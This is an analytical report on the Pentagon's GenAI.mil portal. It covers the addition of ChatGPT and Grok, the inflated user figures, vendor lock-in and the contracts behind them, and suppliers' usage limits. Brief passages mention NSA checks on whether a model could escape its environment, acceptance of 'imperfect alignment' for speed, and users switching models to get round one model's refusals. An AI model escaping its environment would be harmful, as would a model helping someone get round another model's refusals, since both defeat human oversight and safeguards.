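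There is still a case for approving Grok. In June, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned that staff using unauthorized AI tools could leak data. Staff who prefer Grok can now use it in an environment the department controls, which is safer than pasting official documents into the public app.

### Objections in Washington

Senator Elizabeth Warren's September 2025 questions about xAI's award also covered Grok's antisemitic replies and the company's access to sensitive government data, according to SecureWorld. The Next Web's *Grok's federal stall is undercutting SpaceX's IPO growth story* reported that by May 2026 Warren was pressing Hegseth over his department's decision to give Grok access to classified systems despite concerns at the NSA and GSA. The article did not explain those concerns or include a reply from Hegseth.

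By then, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had twice petitioned the White House budget office to suspend all federal use of Grok, citing replies it considered racist, antisemitic or factually wrong. These past outputs are a reason to test the government version for the same faults before relying on it, but they do not show that it has them.

Federal agencies had also shown little interest in Grok by May. GSA's agreement made it almost free, so cost cannot have been the main obstacle. Some agencies may have shared the critics' concerns, and others may have preferred a product they already knew. The department made Grok available to everyone at once on GenAI.mil, so xAI did not have to persuade each office separately.

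xAI and SpaceX did not respond when Vincent asked for comment on the day of the launch. SpaceX also did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's *US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for 'Warfighters'*.

### Musk's several roles

Musk led the Trump administration's drive to cut federal spending in early 2025, and by July his AI company was seeking government contracts potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Fortune pointed out the contrast on the day of xAI's award. Analytics Insight mentioned reports that the White House urged GSA in August 2025 to put Grok back on a list of approved suppliers.

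Favoritism does not entirely explain the timing. In June 2025, a month before the award, Musk and Trump were fighting in public, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. That was an odd time to choose xAI if the department was trying to please Trump, though it may have made the decision earlier.

That quarrel also raised the concern that Musk might withdraw services the government relied on. He responded to Trump by publicly threatening to retire SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft, then NASA's main way of getting astronauts to and from the International Space Station, though SpaceX did not do so. The department later blacklisted Anthropic partly because of a similar fear, that the company might switch off Claude during an operation.

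SpaceX's other government business makes such a dispute riskier for both sides. The company won a $739 million contract from the US Space Force days before Hegseth's January visit, and the US government provides about a fifth of its revenue, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). SpaceX warned investors that a falling-out with the administration could hurt that business. It therefore has a strong reason to keep the department happy, but the department would find it hard to punish SpaceX over a problem with Grok while relying on its rockets and satellites.

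A legal dispute involving one Musk company has affected another before. In 2024, after Musk defied Brazilian court orders to suspend accounts on X, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. X and SpaceX formally had separate owners at the time, but SpaceX now owns both X and Grok.

*Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (YAC News, November 2026) reported that Musk was helping to lead a Pentagon review of weapons. If so, a major supplier would be advising the department on what it needs, a more direct conflict of interest than anything in the Grok agreement. The claim is serious, however, and a single report from a small news site is weak evidence for it.

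SpaceX also does business with Anthropic, the company the department excluded. It rents Anthropic Colossus 1, the data center where it had mainly trained Grok, for $1.25 billion a month, The Next Web reported. Hegseth's original ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic would have prohibited this, but Judge Lin had blocked the ban before the companies announced the deal in May.

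## What the figure of 1.7 million users measures

The Department of War announced on 31 August 2026, in its release on Grok, that GenAI.mil had passed 1.7 million "unique users". This figure counts everyone who had used the portal at least once since it opened. A senior official later estimated that about 500,000 of them used generative AI almost every day. The figure does not measure demand for ChatGPT or Grok, because Gemini had been the only model until that day.

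### The official counts

Officials have given running totals since the first month. Jacob Glassman of the research and engineering directorate gave the earliest at a conference in January, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon's Generative AI Push is 'Game-Changing,' Official Says* (2026). Emil Michael gave the June figure of 1.5 million at the Hudson Institute, as DefenseScoop reported in *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. Michael's deputy, James Mazol, gave the September figure, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026).

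| Date in 2026 | Users so far | Who gave the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Roughly 800,000 | Glassman | GovCIO Media & Research |
| 2 February | 1.1 million | A Pentagon official | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million | Glassman | DefenseScoop |
| 14 May | Over 1.2 million | Cameron Stanley, head of the CDAO | Stanley |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | Michael | DefenseScoop |
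| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | CDAO | CDAO |
| 30 June | 1.7 million | Stanley | Edwards |
| 2 July (date of report) | Almost 1.7 million | The department | Kelley |
| 31 August | Over 1.7 million | The department | Department of War |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | Mazol | Harper |

Growth was uneven. Almost half of the 1.7 million had used the portal within a month of its launch, soon after the pop-up message and Hegseth's order to log in. The total rose by only about 100,000 between early February and late April, then by about 500,000 from late April to the end of June.

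Part of that second surge may come from outdated figures. On 14 May, Stanley gave a House subcommittee a total of "over 1.2 million", while Michael gave it 1.4 million. Eight days later, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million, citing a LinkedIn post by Michael's own office. The number of people who have ever used a website should not fall, so at least one of these totals was probably out of date. The table is a fair guide to overall growth but not to changes in any particular week.

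### What counts as a user

The department counts each unique user once, however often that person comes back, so someone who clicked on the pop-up in December, asked one question and never returned counts the same as someone who works with Gemini all day. It is also unclear whether a person has to ask a question to be counted. The department said in August that the portal had "onboarded" its 1.7 million users, which could just mean that they had signed in, perhaps only to follow Hegseth's order.

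The total presumably also includes people who have since left the department, such as a contractor who used the portal in January and left in March, unless the department removes people when they go. The number of staff covers only the people who work there at a given time, so comparing the two would make the portal's reach among current staff look slightly larger than it is.

The number of prompts gives a better idea of how much people used the portal. The LinkedIn post that CDO Magazine cited reported more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 for each of the 1.3 million users. That is about two a week for someone who had used the portal since it opened. Another official's figure of 65 million, also from May, gives a similar average. Users had also uploaded 6.9 million documents, about five each.

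An average of two prompts a week is very little, since a person polishing a single memo can easily send five or six. A minority of heavy users probably sent most of the prompts, in which case many of the others hardly used the portal after trying it.

### What share of the staff?

Mazol's estimate in September is the best public evidence on regular use. He said "about half a million" of the 1.7 million were power users, meaning people who "seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day" for their jobs. That is about 29% of everyone who had tried the portal. The estimate was rough, and he did not say how many days a week a person had to use AI to count as a power user.

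The shares of total staff depend on how many people work for the department. The department put the number at "more than 3 million" in its August release, and Mazol also used 3 million. Michael used 3.5 million in June, and some news reports repeated his figure.

| | Share of 3 million staff | Share of 3.5 million staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million who had ever used the portal | 57% | 49% |
| 500,000 who used AI almost every day | 17% | 14% |

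The portal has therefore reached either most of the staff or slightly less than half, depending on which staff total is used. Michael did not explain where the extra half million people in the higher total came from. The lower total is better because the department gave it as the number of people who could use the portal and has repeated it in formal announcements. Neither total exactly matches the group with access, since some Coast Guard personnel, who are not part of the department, reportedly have access too.

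About 1.1 million people had used GenAI.mil by February, when OpenAI described it as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". Three million was the number of people allowed to use it.

It would be unreasonable to expect all 3 million to sign up. Glassman told DefenseScoop that the department employs "a lot of mechanics" and other people who do not sit at a computer all day. The share of office workers who have signed up is therefore probably well above 57%, but the department has not published that figure. Glassman called the number of users "an interesting indicator" and said he cared more about whether the tool made work more efficient.

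### The "1.5 million daily users"

In June, The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users. The mistake of calling them daily users seems to have started with Michael, who said at the Hudson Institute that "one-and-a-half-million people out of three-and-a-half million" were "using AI every day". DefenseScoop quoted the remark but described the 1.5 million simply as people who use the portal.

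Michael was almost certainly giving the number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil. His figure fits the series of running totals, and eleven days later the CDAO said that over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil. If 1.5 million people had been using it every day in June, Mazol's estimate would mean that two-thirds of them had stopped using it daily by September, while officials were still celebrating the portal's growth.

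The number of prompts also makes the daily figure hard to believe. If 1.5 million people each sent one prompt every working day, they would send 7.5 million a week. The average from the launch to late May was about 2.4 million a week, so the weekly total would have had to triple in about three weeks.

### The baseline of 80,000

Officials compare the portal's users with an earlier figure of 80,000, but they have not been consistent about what it refers to. Michael said in June that the department had 80,000 AI users in December. In September, Mazol said that "roughly 80,000 people in the department" were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. He mentioned the "homebrew" models that the Air Force's research laboratory and others had built.

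Both descriptions refer to the use of generative AI across the whole department before GenAI.mil. The Next Web instead treated the 80,000 as the portal's own users at launch, and attributed the later growth partly to the arrival of Gemini. But GenAI.mil launched with Gemini, so the portal never had 80,000 users without it.

Mazol's date is easier to accept than Michael's. More than 700,000 people had tried NIPRGPT, so the department can't have had only 80,000 AI users in December 2025 if "user" means anyone who had ever tried a tool. Michael's figure could be right if it counted only regular AI users, but then it isn't comparable with the 1.5 million people who had used the portal at least once.

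This makes a big difference to the apparent growth:

- **From 80,000 to 1.7 million:** about 21 times as many users, but possibly a comparison of regular users with everyone who had ever signed in.
- **From 700,000 to 1.7 million:** about 2.4 times as many, comparing everyone who had tried NIPRGPT with everyone who had tried GenAI.mil.
- **From 80,000 to 500,000:** about six times as many, if the 80,000 were regular users.

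The second comparison leaves out people who had used only other tools, such as the Army's CamoGPT, so the real increase in people who had tried AI at work was probably smaller. Still, GenAI.mil spread faster than NIPRGPT, which had been available for a year and a half. The "1,775% boost in AI use" in the title of Rogelberg's article is the increase from 80,000 to 1.5 million, so it has the same weakness as the first comparison.

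### Did 2 million people use it in one week?

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), a Defense One report, gave a much higher figure on 24 September, two days after Mazol's speech. The figure came from the Pentagon's top AI officer, the post Stanley holds. Taken literally, it contradicts Mazol, because a portal that only 1.7 million people have ever used cannot have 2 million different users in a week.

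Mazol's figure may have been out of date, since Stanley had already given 1.7 million at the end of June and ChatGPT and Grok could have attracted new users in September. But for 2 million different people to use the portal in a single week, at least 300,000 would have had to join since that figure was current, and more if any of the earlier users did not use it that week. Two million people would be two-thirds of the department's staff, including mechanics.

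The figure more likely includes some people more than once. If the department adds up the number of users on each day of the week, half a million people who use the portal on four or five days would alone produce a total of 2 million to 2.5 million. That is close to the reported figure and fits Mazol's estimate of near-daily use. The department might also count users separately for each model, so a person who tried all three in September would appear three times. Or Stanley may have meant that the running total passed 2 million that week.

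None of these explanations is confirmed, so the 2 million figure cannot safely replace the 1.7 million, and dividing it by 3 million does not establish that 67% of the staff use GenAI.mil every week. The department does not appear to have published a newer running total by early December.

### Gemini's users, not ChatGPT's or Grok's

ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive on the portal until 31 August, the day the department announced the 1.7 million, so they could hardly have contributed to it. Some articles gave the wrong impression that the portal grew with several models on it. The Next Web wrote in mid-June that the department had already added ChatGPT and Grok, and Edwards listed xAI's model among those on the portal in early July.

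The reported total barely changed between early July, when it was "almost 1.7 million", and the end of August, when it was "over 1.7 million". Because these figures are rounded, there could have been some growth between them, but probably no more than about 150,000 people. The reported total had risen by about 200,000 in the 18 days before Stanley's speech on 30 June.

A count of everyone who has ever tried the portal grows more slowly as fewer people are left to try it, so slower growth does not mean that people were using the portal less. The same users may have been sending more prompts. Slower growth also does not show that people who had not signed up were waiting for another model, since many of them may have had no use for a chatbot at work.

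Mazol's total was still 1.7 million three weeks after the new models arrived. If that figure was current, ChatGPT and Grok had not brought in many new users. They could still have been popular with existing users, because switching from Gemini to ChatGPT does not change the total.

To judge demand for several models, the department would need to publish how many people use each one, how often they return to it and how many use more than one. It does not appear to have released any of this. The figures would also help it manage costs. At the same conference as Mazol, Stanley said that the department did not have enough computing capacity and needed to ensure its models were "fit for purpose", according to Harper. A count of unique users does not show whether staff are using an expensive model for simple tasks such as shortening emails.

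## Whether three models end dependence on one company

Adding two models made the department less dependent on Google. If Gemini stopped working, staff could ask ChatGPT or Grok instead, which they could not have done on the portal before 31 August. Moving their agents would be harder. All three models also depend on one portal, one approval process and a limited supply of computing power. Having more suppliers also makes it easier for the department to reject any one company's limits on military use.

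### Why the department wanted several models

In its release on Grok, the Department of War said that adding another model was "eliminating vendor lock". The same day, an unnamed official told Vincent more cautiously that the department would "continue to build" an architecture that prevents it. The official's version is easier to defend, because a second model does little to reduce the dependence of an office that has all its work stored in the first.

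Emil Michael gave the fullest explanation on 10 September. Vincent reported that he told reporters it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic. He asked what would have happened if that model had been Gemini, or another that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". He said the leading company changes every month, maybe every week.

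Michael was talking about the classified networks, where Claude had been the only model. But his argument applies equally to GenAI.mil, which his directorate ran with only Gemini for almost nine months after launch.

Officials also expected the models to suit different tasks. The defense official who preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text told Nextgov that the department wanted people to have the choice "if they prefer one for a certain task". The official's preference was one person's impression, and the department has not published a comparison of the three models on office work. Users can also check one model's answer against another's, which should catch some errors, though models trained on much of the same public text may well make the same mistake.

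The department had promised several models before its break with Anthropic, so the plan was not a response to that dispute. At the launch in December 2025, the CDAO called Gemini "the first of several frontier AI capabilities" on the portal, and Michael confirmed to DefenseScoop that other companies' models would follow. The dispute later gave officials a clear example of the risk of depending on one company.

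### How the suppliers compare

| | Gemini | ChatGPT Mil | Grok for Government | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement for the portal | No date announced | 9 February 2026 | 22 December 2025 | None |
| Launch | 9 December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Never |
| Delay from agreement to launch | Unknown | 203 days | 252 days | Not applicable |
| Main tool for recurring work | Agents | Custom GPTs | Playbooks | Not applicable |
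| "All lawful uses" | Accepted | Accepted, with OpenAI's own safeguards | Accepted | Refused, over two limits |

Counting from the 2025 prototype awards gives a rough comparison of delays that includes Google, although those awards probably did not pay for the portal. Gemini launched 148 days after Google's award, Grok 413 days after xAI's and ChatGPT 441 days after OpenAI's. Google therefore had a long head start, during which staff got used to its product and built agents with its tools.

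The table also shows that the department has, or wants, little choice over usage terms. All the suppliers on the portal accepted the same condition, and the company that refused it is absent.

### The 30-day target

The department had set itself a much faster pace. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo of 9 January from Pete Hegseth, made GenAI.mil one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The department cites this memo as the AI Acceleration Strategy in its releases about the portal. Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion for buying models.

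The 30-day target runs from a model's public release, so it is not directly comparable with the 203 and 252 days in the table. A supplier's first launch also includes building a secure environment, which later updates can reuse, so updates are the fairer test. The only update with a known delay, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took eight weeks to reach the portal, almost twice the time allowed.

ChatGPT Mil probably missed it too, since it reportedly launched with GPT-5.4 at least two months after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5.

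Security approval is one likely reason for the delay. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in June that the department's process for authorizing software could take up to two years, so a model might be out of date before anyone could use it, Edwards reported. The department was testing AI agents that could do some of the paperwork. ChatGPT took about seven months from agreement to launch and Grok about eight, well under two years but far longer than 30 days.

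Meeting the target would carry its own risk, because a month is a short time for the National Security Agency to look for ways that a new model could escape its environment. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not behave as intended. He also set up a monthly board that could waive requirements not set by law.

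The delays weaken Michael's argument about the changing lead. If the best model changes every month and updates take two months, all the models staff can choose from may have fallen behind. Staff are still better protected than before against one supplier falling a year behind. But they can't switch to Claude when it leads, because the department has ruled it out.

### Moving an agent to ChatGPT Mil

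Changing supplier is easy for ordinary chat, because the user can open another model and type the same request. Switching an agent to another supplier takes more work.

Suppose an office has a Gemini agent that prepares reading for a weekly meeting. The agent has a page of instructions, 24 reference files and a connection to a shared folder. It uses two "subagents", one to summarize documents and another to check the format, and it runs automatically every Monday morning. Google Cloud offers all these features in the commercial version of Agent Designer, though the version on GenAI.mil may have fewer.

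The office decides to move to ChatGPT Mil, where the closest equivalent is a custom GPT. In the public version of ChatGPT, a custom GPT can hold instructions, uploaded files and suggested opening prompts, according to OpenAI's help page.

| Part of the Gemini agent | Does it carry over? | What the office has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes, as text | Paste them in, test them and adjust the wording |
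| 24 reference files | Yes | Upload them again, perhaps combining some |
| Two subagents | Only their instructions | Merge these into one set, or make a custom GPT for each |
| Connection to the shared folder | No | Set up a new one if the portal allows it, or upload files by hand |
| Monday schedule | No | Start the task by hand, unless ChatGPT Mil has a scheduling feature |
| Access for the team | No | Share the new custom GPT |

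The office might have to combine files because OpenAI has limited each custom GPT to 20 files, according to a help page quoted in *Limits on source uploads for custom GPTs*, a thread on the company's user forum. The limit may be different in ChatGPT Mil. A public custom GPT can use either apps or "actions" (links to other software that the GPT's maker defines), but not both, according to OpenAI's *Knowledge in GPTs*.

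The office has adjusted its instructions over several months to suit Gemini, and another model may interpret them differently. "Keep it brief" could produce half a page from one and two pages from the other. It would be sensible to compare both models on the material for a few past meetings before switching.

The office also needs its own copies of the files and instructions, as NIPRGPT's users did when the Air Force closed it. If the instructions exist only in Agent Designer, someone has to save a copy before the office loses access.

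Moving to Grok would probably be similar, with a playbook replacing the custom GPT. The written instructions should carry over, but the department has not said whether a playbook can hold files or run on a schedule.

For a simple agent, all this might take an afternoon. If staff regularly used 10,000 agents and each took four hours to move, the total would be 40,000 hours, or about 19 people working for a year. The number of agents and the hours per agent are both guesses, but if they are roughly right, the department as a whole could probably manage to leave Gemini. Most of the work would fall on the offices with the most complicated agents, and it would be hardest at short notice.

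An office that moves may soon have to move again. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs in favor of plugins, which combine instructions, files and connections to other software. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date and 11 February for FedRAMP workspaces. It does not mention ChatGPT Mil. If the February date applies there, a custom GPT made on launch day will last less than six months.

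OpenAI is helping people move from custom GPTs to plugins, but no supplier has announced similar help for moving an agent from Gemini to ChatGPT or Grok. Suppliers have little commercial reason to help customers leave.

Even an imperfect alternative should help the department negotiate. Google's promotional price of 47 cents per agency may end in December 2026, and the department can now compare Google's next offer with OpenAI's and SpaceX's. This will help more if Google believes the department would leave.

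### The official who "can't build agents"

In September, an official with access to GenAI.mil complained to Vincent that it had no application programming interface (API), which would let other software send requests to the models. The official added, "I can't build agents." Yet the department had counted more than 100,000 agents on the portal by April.

"Agent" probably means different things in the two statements. Most agents on GenAI.mil are sets of instructions and files that work inside Gemini. They can draft a report, but a person then has to copy it into an email or another program. The official was comparing the portal with Claude at home, and then complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox. That suggests the official wanted agents that act in other programs, such as one that reads incoming requests, finds the right form and prepares a reply.

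It is also possible that the official did not know about Agent Designer. But the first explanation fits the rest of the complaint better.

The missing API adds to vendor lock-in because people who switch models have to move their work by hand. With an API that worked the same way for all three models, an office could write a program once and change the model behind it, perhaps by editing one setting. But the lack of an API also limits lock-in, because nobody can have built software that depends on reaching Gemini through the portal, so there is less to rebuild if Gemini is removed.

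The second effect will disappear as the department connects the models to email and other systems. If the department uses each company's own connections, changing suppliers will become harder. A common interface would avoid much of that difficulty.

### What the three models share

Staff log in to all three models through the same portal, so if it failed, they would lose all three at once. In February, the Department of War reported "100% uptime since launch", though that covered only two months and one model. The shared portal limits how much protection extra models can give, but it does not create dependence on a company, because the department runs it.

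They also go through the same security checks at DISA and the National Security Agency. If the department lost one of its three suppliers, adding a replacement from outside the portal would probably take more than half a year, judging by its experience with Grok and ChatGPT.

Computing power may be the tightest constraint. According to Harper, Stanley said in September, "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me," and added that the shortage of computing power affected the whole industry.

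The shortage matters most if one model fails. Suppose most of the portal's half a million near-daily users still prefer Gemini, and it goes offline on a Monday morning. Many of them would turn to ChatGPT and Grok within the hour. The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil "is built for scale to support more than 3 million" staff, but that may only mean that 3 million can have access, not that they can all use it heavily at once. OpenAI also couldn't lend capacity from its public service.

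Reserving spare capacity for such a day would be expensive, and the department has not said whether it has any in reserve. It also has not said which government clouds host ChatGPT Mil and Grok. If both run on the same cloud, a single outage could stop both.

Some critics think the department's main problem is its reliance on the technology industry as a whole. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, trace this reliance to a decades-long policy of leaving technology development to private companies. The government expected competition to make development faster and cheaper. But after the Cold War the defense industry consolidated into a few dominant firms, competition dwindled, and costs did not fall.

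Their main example is the Maven Smart System. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT are tools within it, so when the department replaced Claude, it still licensed the system from Palantir. The department is in a stronger position with GenAI.mil because it runs the platform itself and licenses only the models.

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee important parts of its AI, especially the systems that hold its data. They accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first, and they still want the government to buy commercial technology where that makes sense.

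The department is unlikely to build its own rival to Gemini or ChatGPT, given how much the companies spend on AI. But it could keep control of the material used with the models, including staff members' files, instructions and records of which answers were good. In the weekly meeting example, that would remove much of the work of switching models.

### Rules against vendor lock

In an April 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, the White House budget office told agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in through contract terms, such as those for moving data and models to another supplier. The memo exempts national security systems. GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, but some unclassified systems count as national security systems, so it is unclear whether the memo covers GenAI.mil.

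Hegseth set a stricter rule in his January strategy, telling officials who manage AI purchases to require "modular open system architectures", which let the department replace one part without rebuilding the rest. Suppliers must document their connections well enough for another company to use them without the original contractor's help. A portal with three separate products, no API and no known way to transfer agents does not look much like such an architecture, although Hegseth may have been thinking more of weapons and other large systems than of office chatbots.

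Another part of the strategy could eventually leave the portal with fewer suppliers. Hegseth wanted the CDAO to measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help, and to decide which to fund or retire mainly on those results. If most staff stay with Gemini out of habit, the measurements could become a reason to drop Grok or ChatGPT. A little-used model could still serve as a backup if the department lost Gemini, but keeping it for that purpose would look wasteful while Gemini remained available.

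### What happens to suppliers' limits

Michael sees a single supplier as a threat to the government's authority. In an interview that Toh and Mullins quote, he argued against leaving the military's rules and policies to "one private company". Hegseth had made the same point to Anthropic when he rejected any supplier veto. In his January strategy, he ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts.

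But a buyer with several suppliers can also refuse any limit that one of them proposes, including a sensible one. Toh and Mullins describe a similar case, writing that the Pentagon "won the immediate fight" with Anthropic by making deals with other companies, which appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

The Anthropic case only partly supports Michael's argument. Claude was the only model on the classified networks, so Anthropic was the supplier most likely to have a veto, yet the department rejected its terms and excluded it. Depending on one supplier made the change slow and awkward, and replacing Claude took about seven months, but the department did not have to accept Anthropic's limits. Anthropic could not switch Claude off, and it had offered to help with the move. On GenAI.mil, where Gemini was already running, the department went without a second model because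 it refused Anthropic's terms, but nothing was interrupted.

Michael's argument is stronger when a supplier leaves suddenly or on bad terms. A department that relied on one model would then have a gap of several months, and the threat of that gap could give the supplier influence over policy. Having alternatives removes much of that threat.

The case gives the critics more support. Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" for the portal before OpenAI did, and some OpenAI employees wanted a deal partly to keep Grok from gaining an advantage. If OpenAI had refused alongside Anthropic, the department would still have had two suppliers. A company that refused alone could not preserve a limit and risked losing business to a rival.

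OpenAI's experience suggests that suppliers can still win some protections. In March it obtained extra wording on surveillance for its classified work, and it says it rejected the department's request for "minimal refusal rates". Public criticism probably helped it get the surveillance wording. The timing may have helped too, because the department had just banned the only model on its classified networks and needed a replacement. The department has since signed agreements with eight companies for those networks, so the next supplier to ask for a limit may find it harder to get one.

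Having several models also means that GenAI.mil users can now try another when one refuses a request. This helps when a model refuses a legitimate prompt, as Claude did with some health agency staff in 2025. But it also helps people whose requests should be refused, such as an analyst trying to build profiles of Americans from unclassified personal data. If the three models have different safeguards, the least strict one largely determines what a persistent user can do on the portal.

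Limits set by law would not have this weakness, because they would apply whichever company the department chose. Unless Congress adds to existing law, any further protections depend on what individual companies can negotiate.

The department had replaced a reluctant supplier before. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, the program behind today's Maven system, after thousands of its employees protested. Toh and Mullins note that Palantir quickly took over the contract. By February 2026, Google itself had accepted "all lawful uses."
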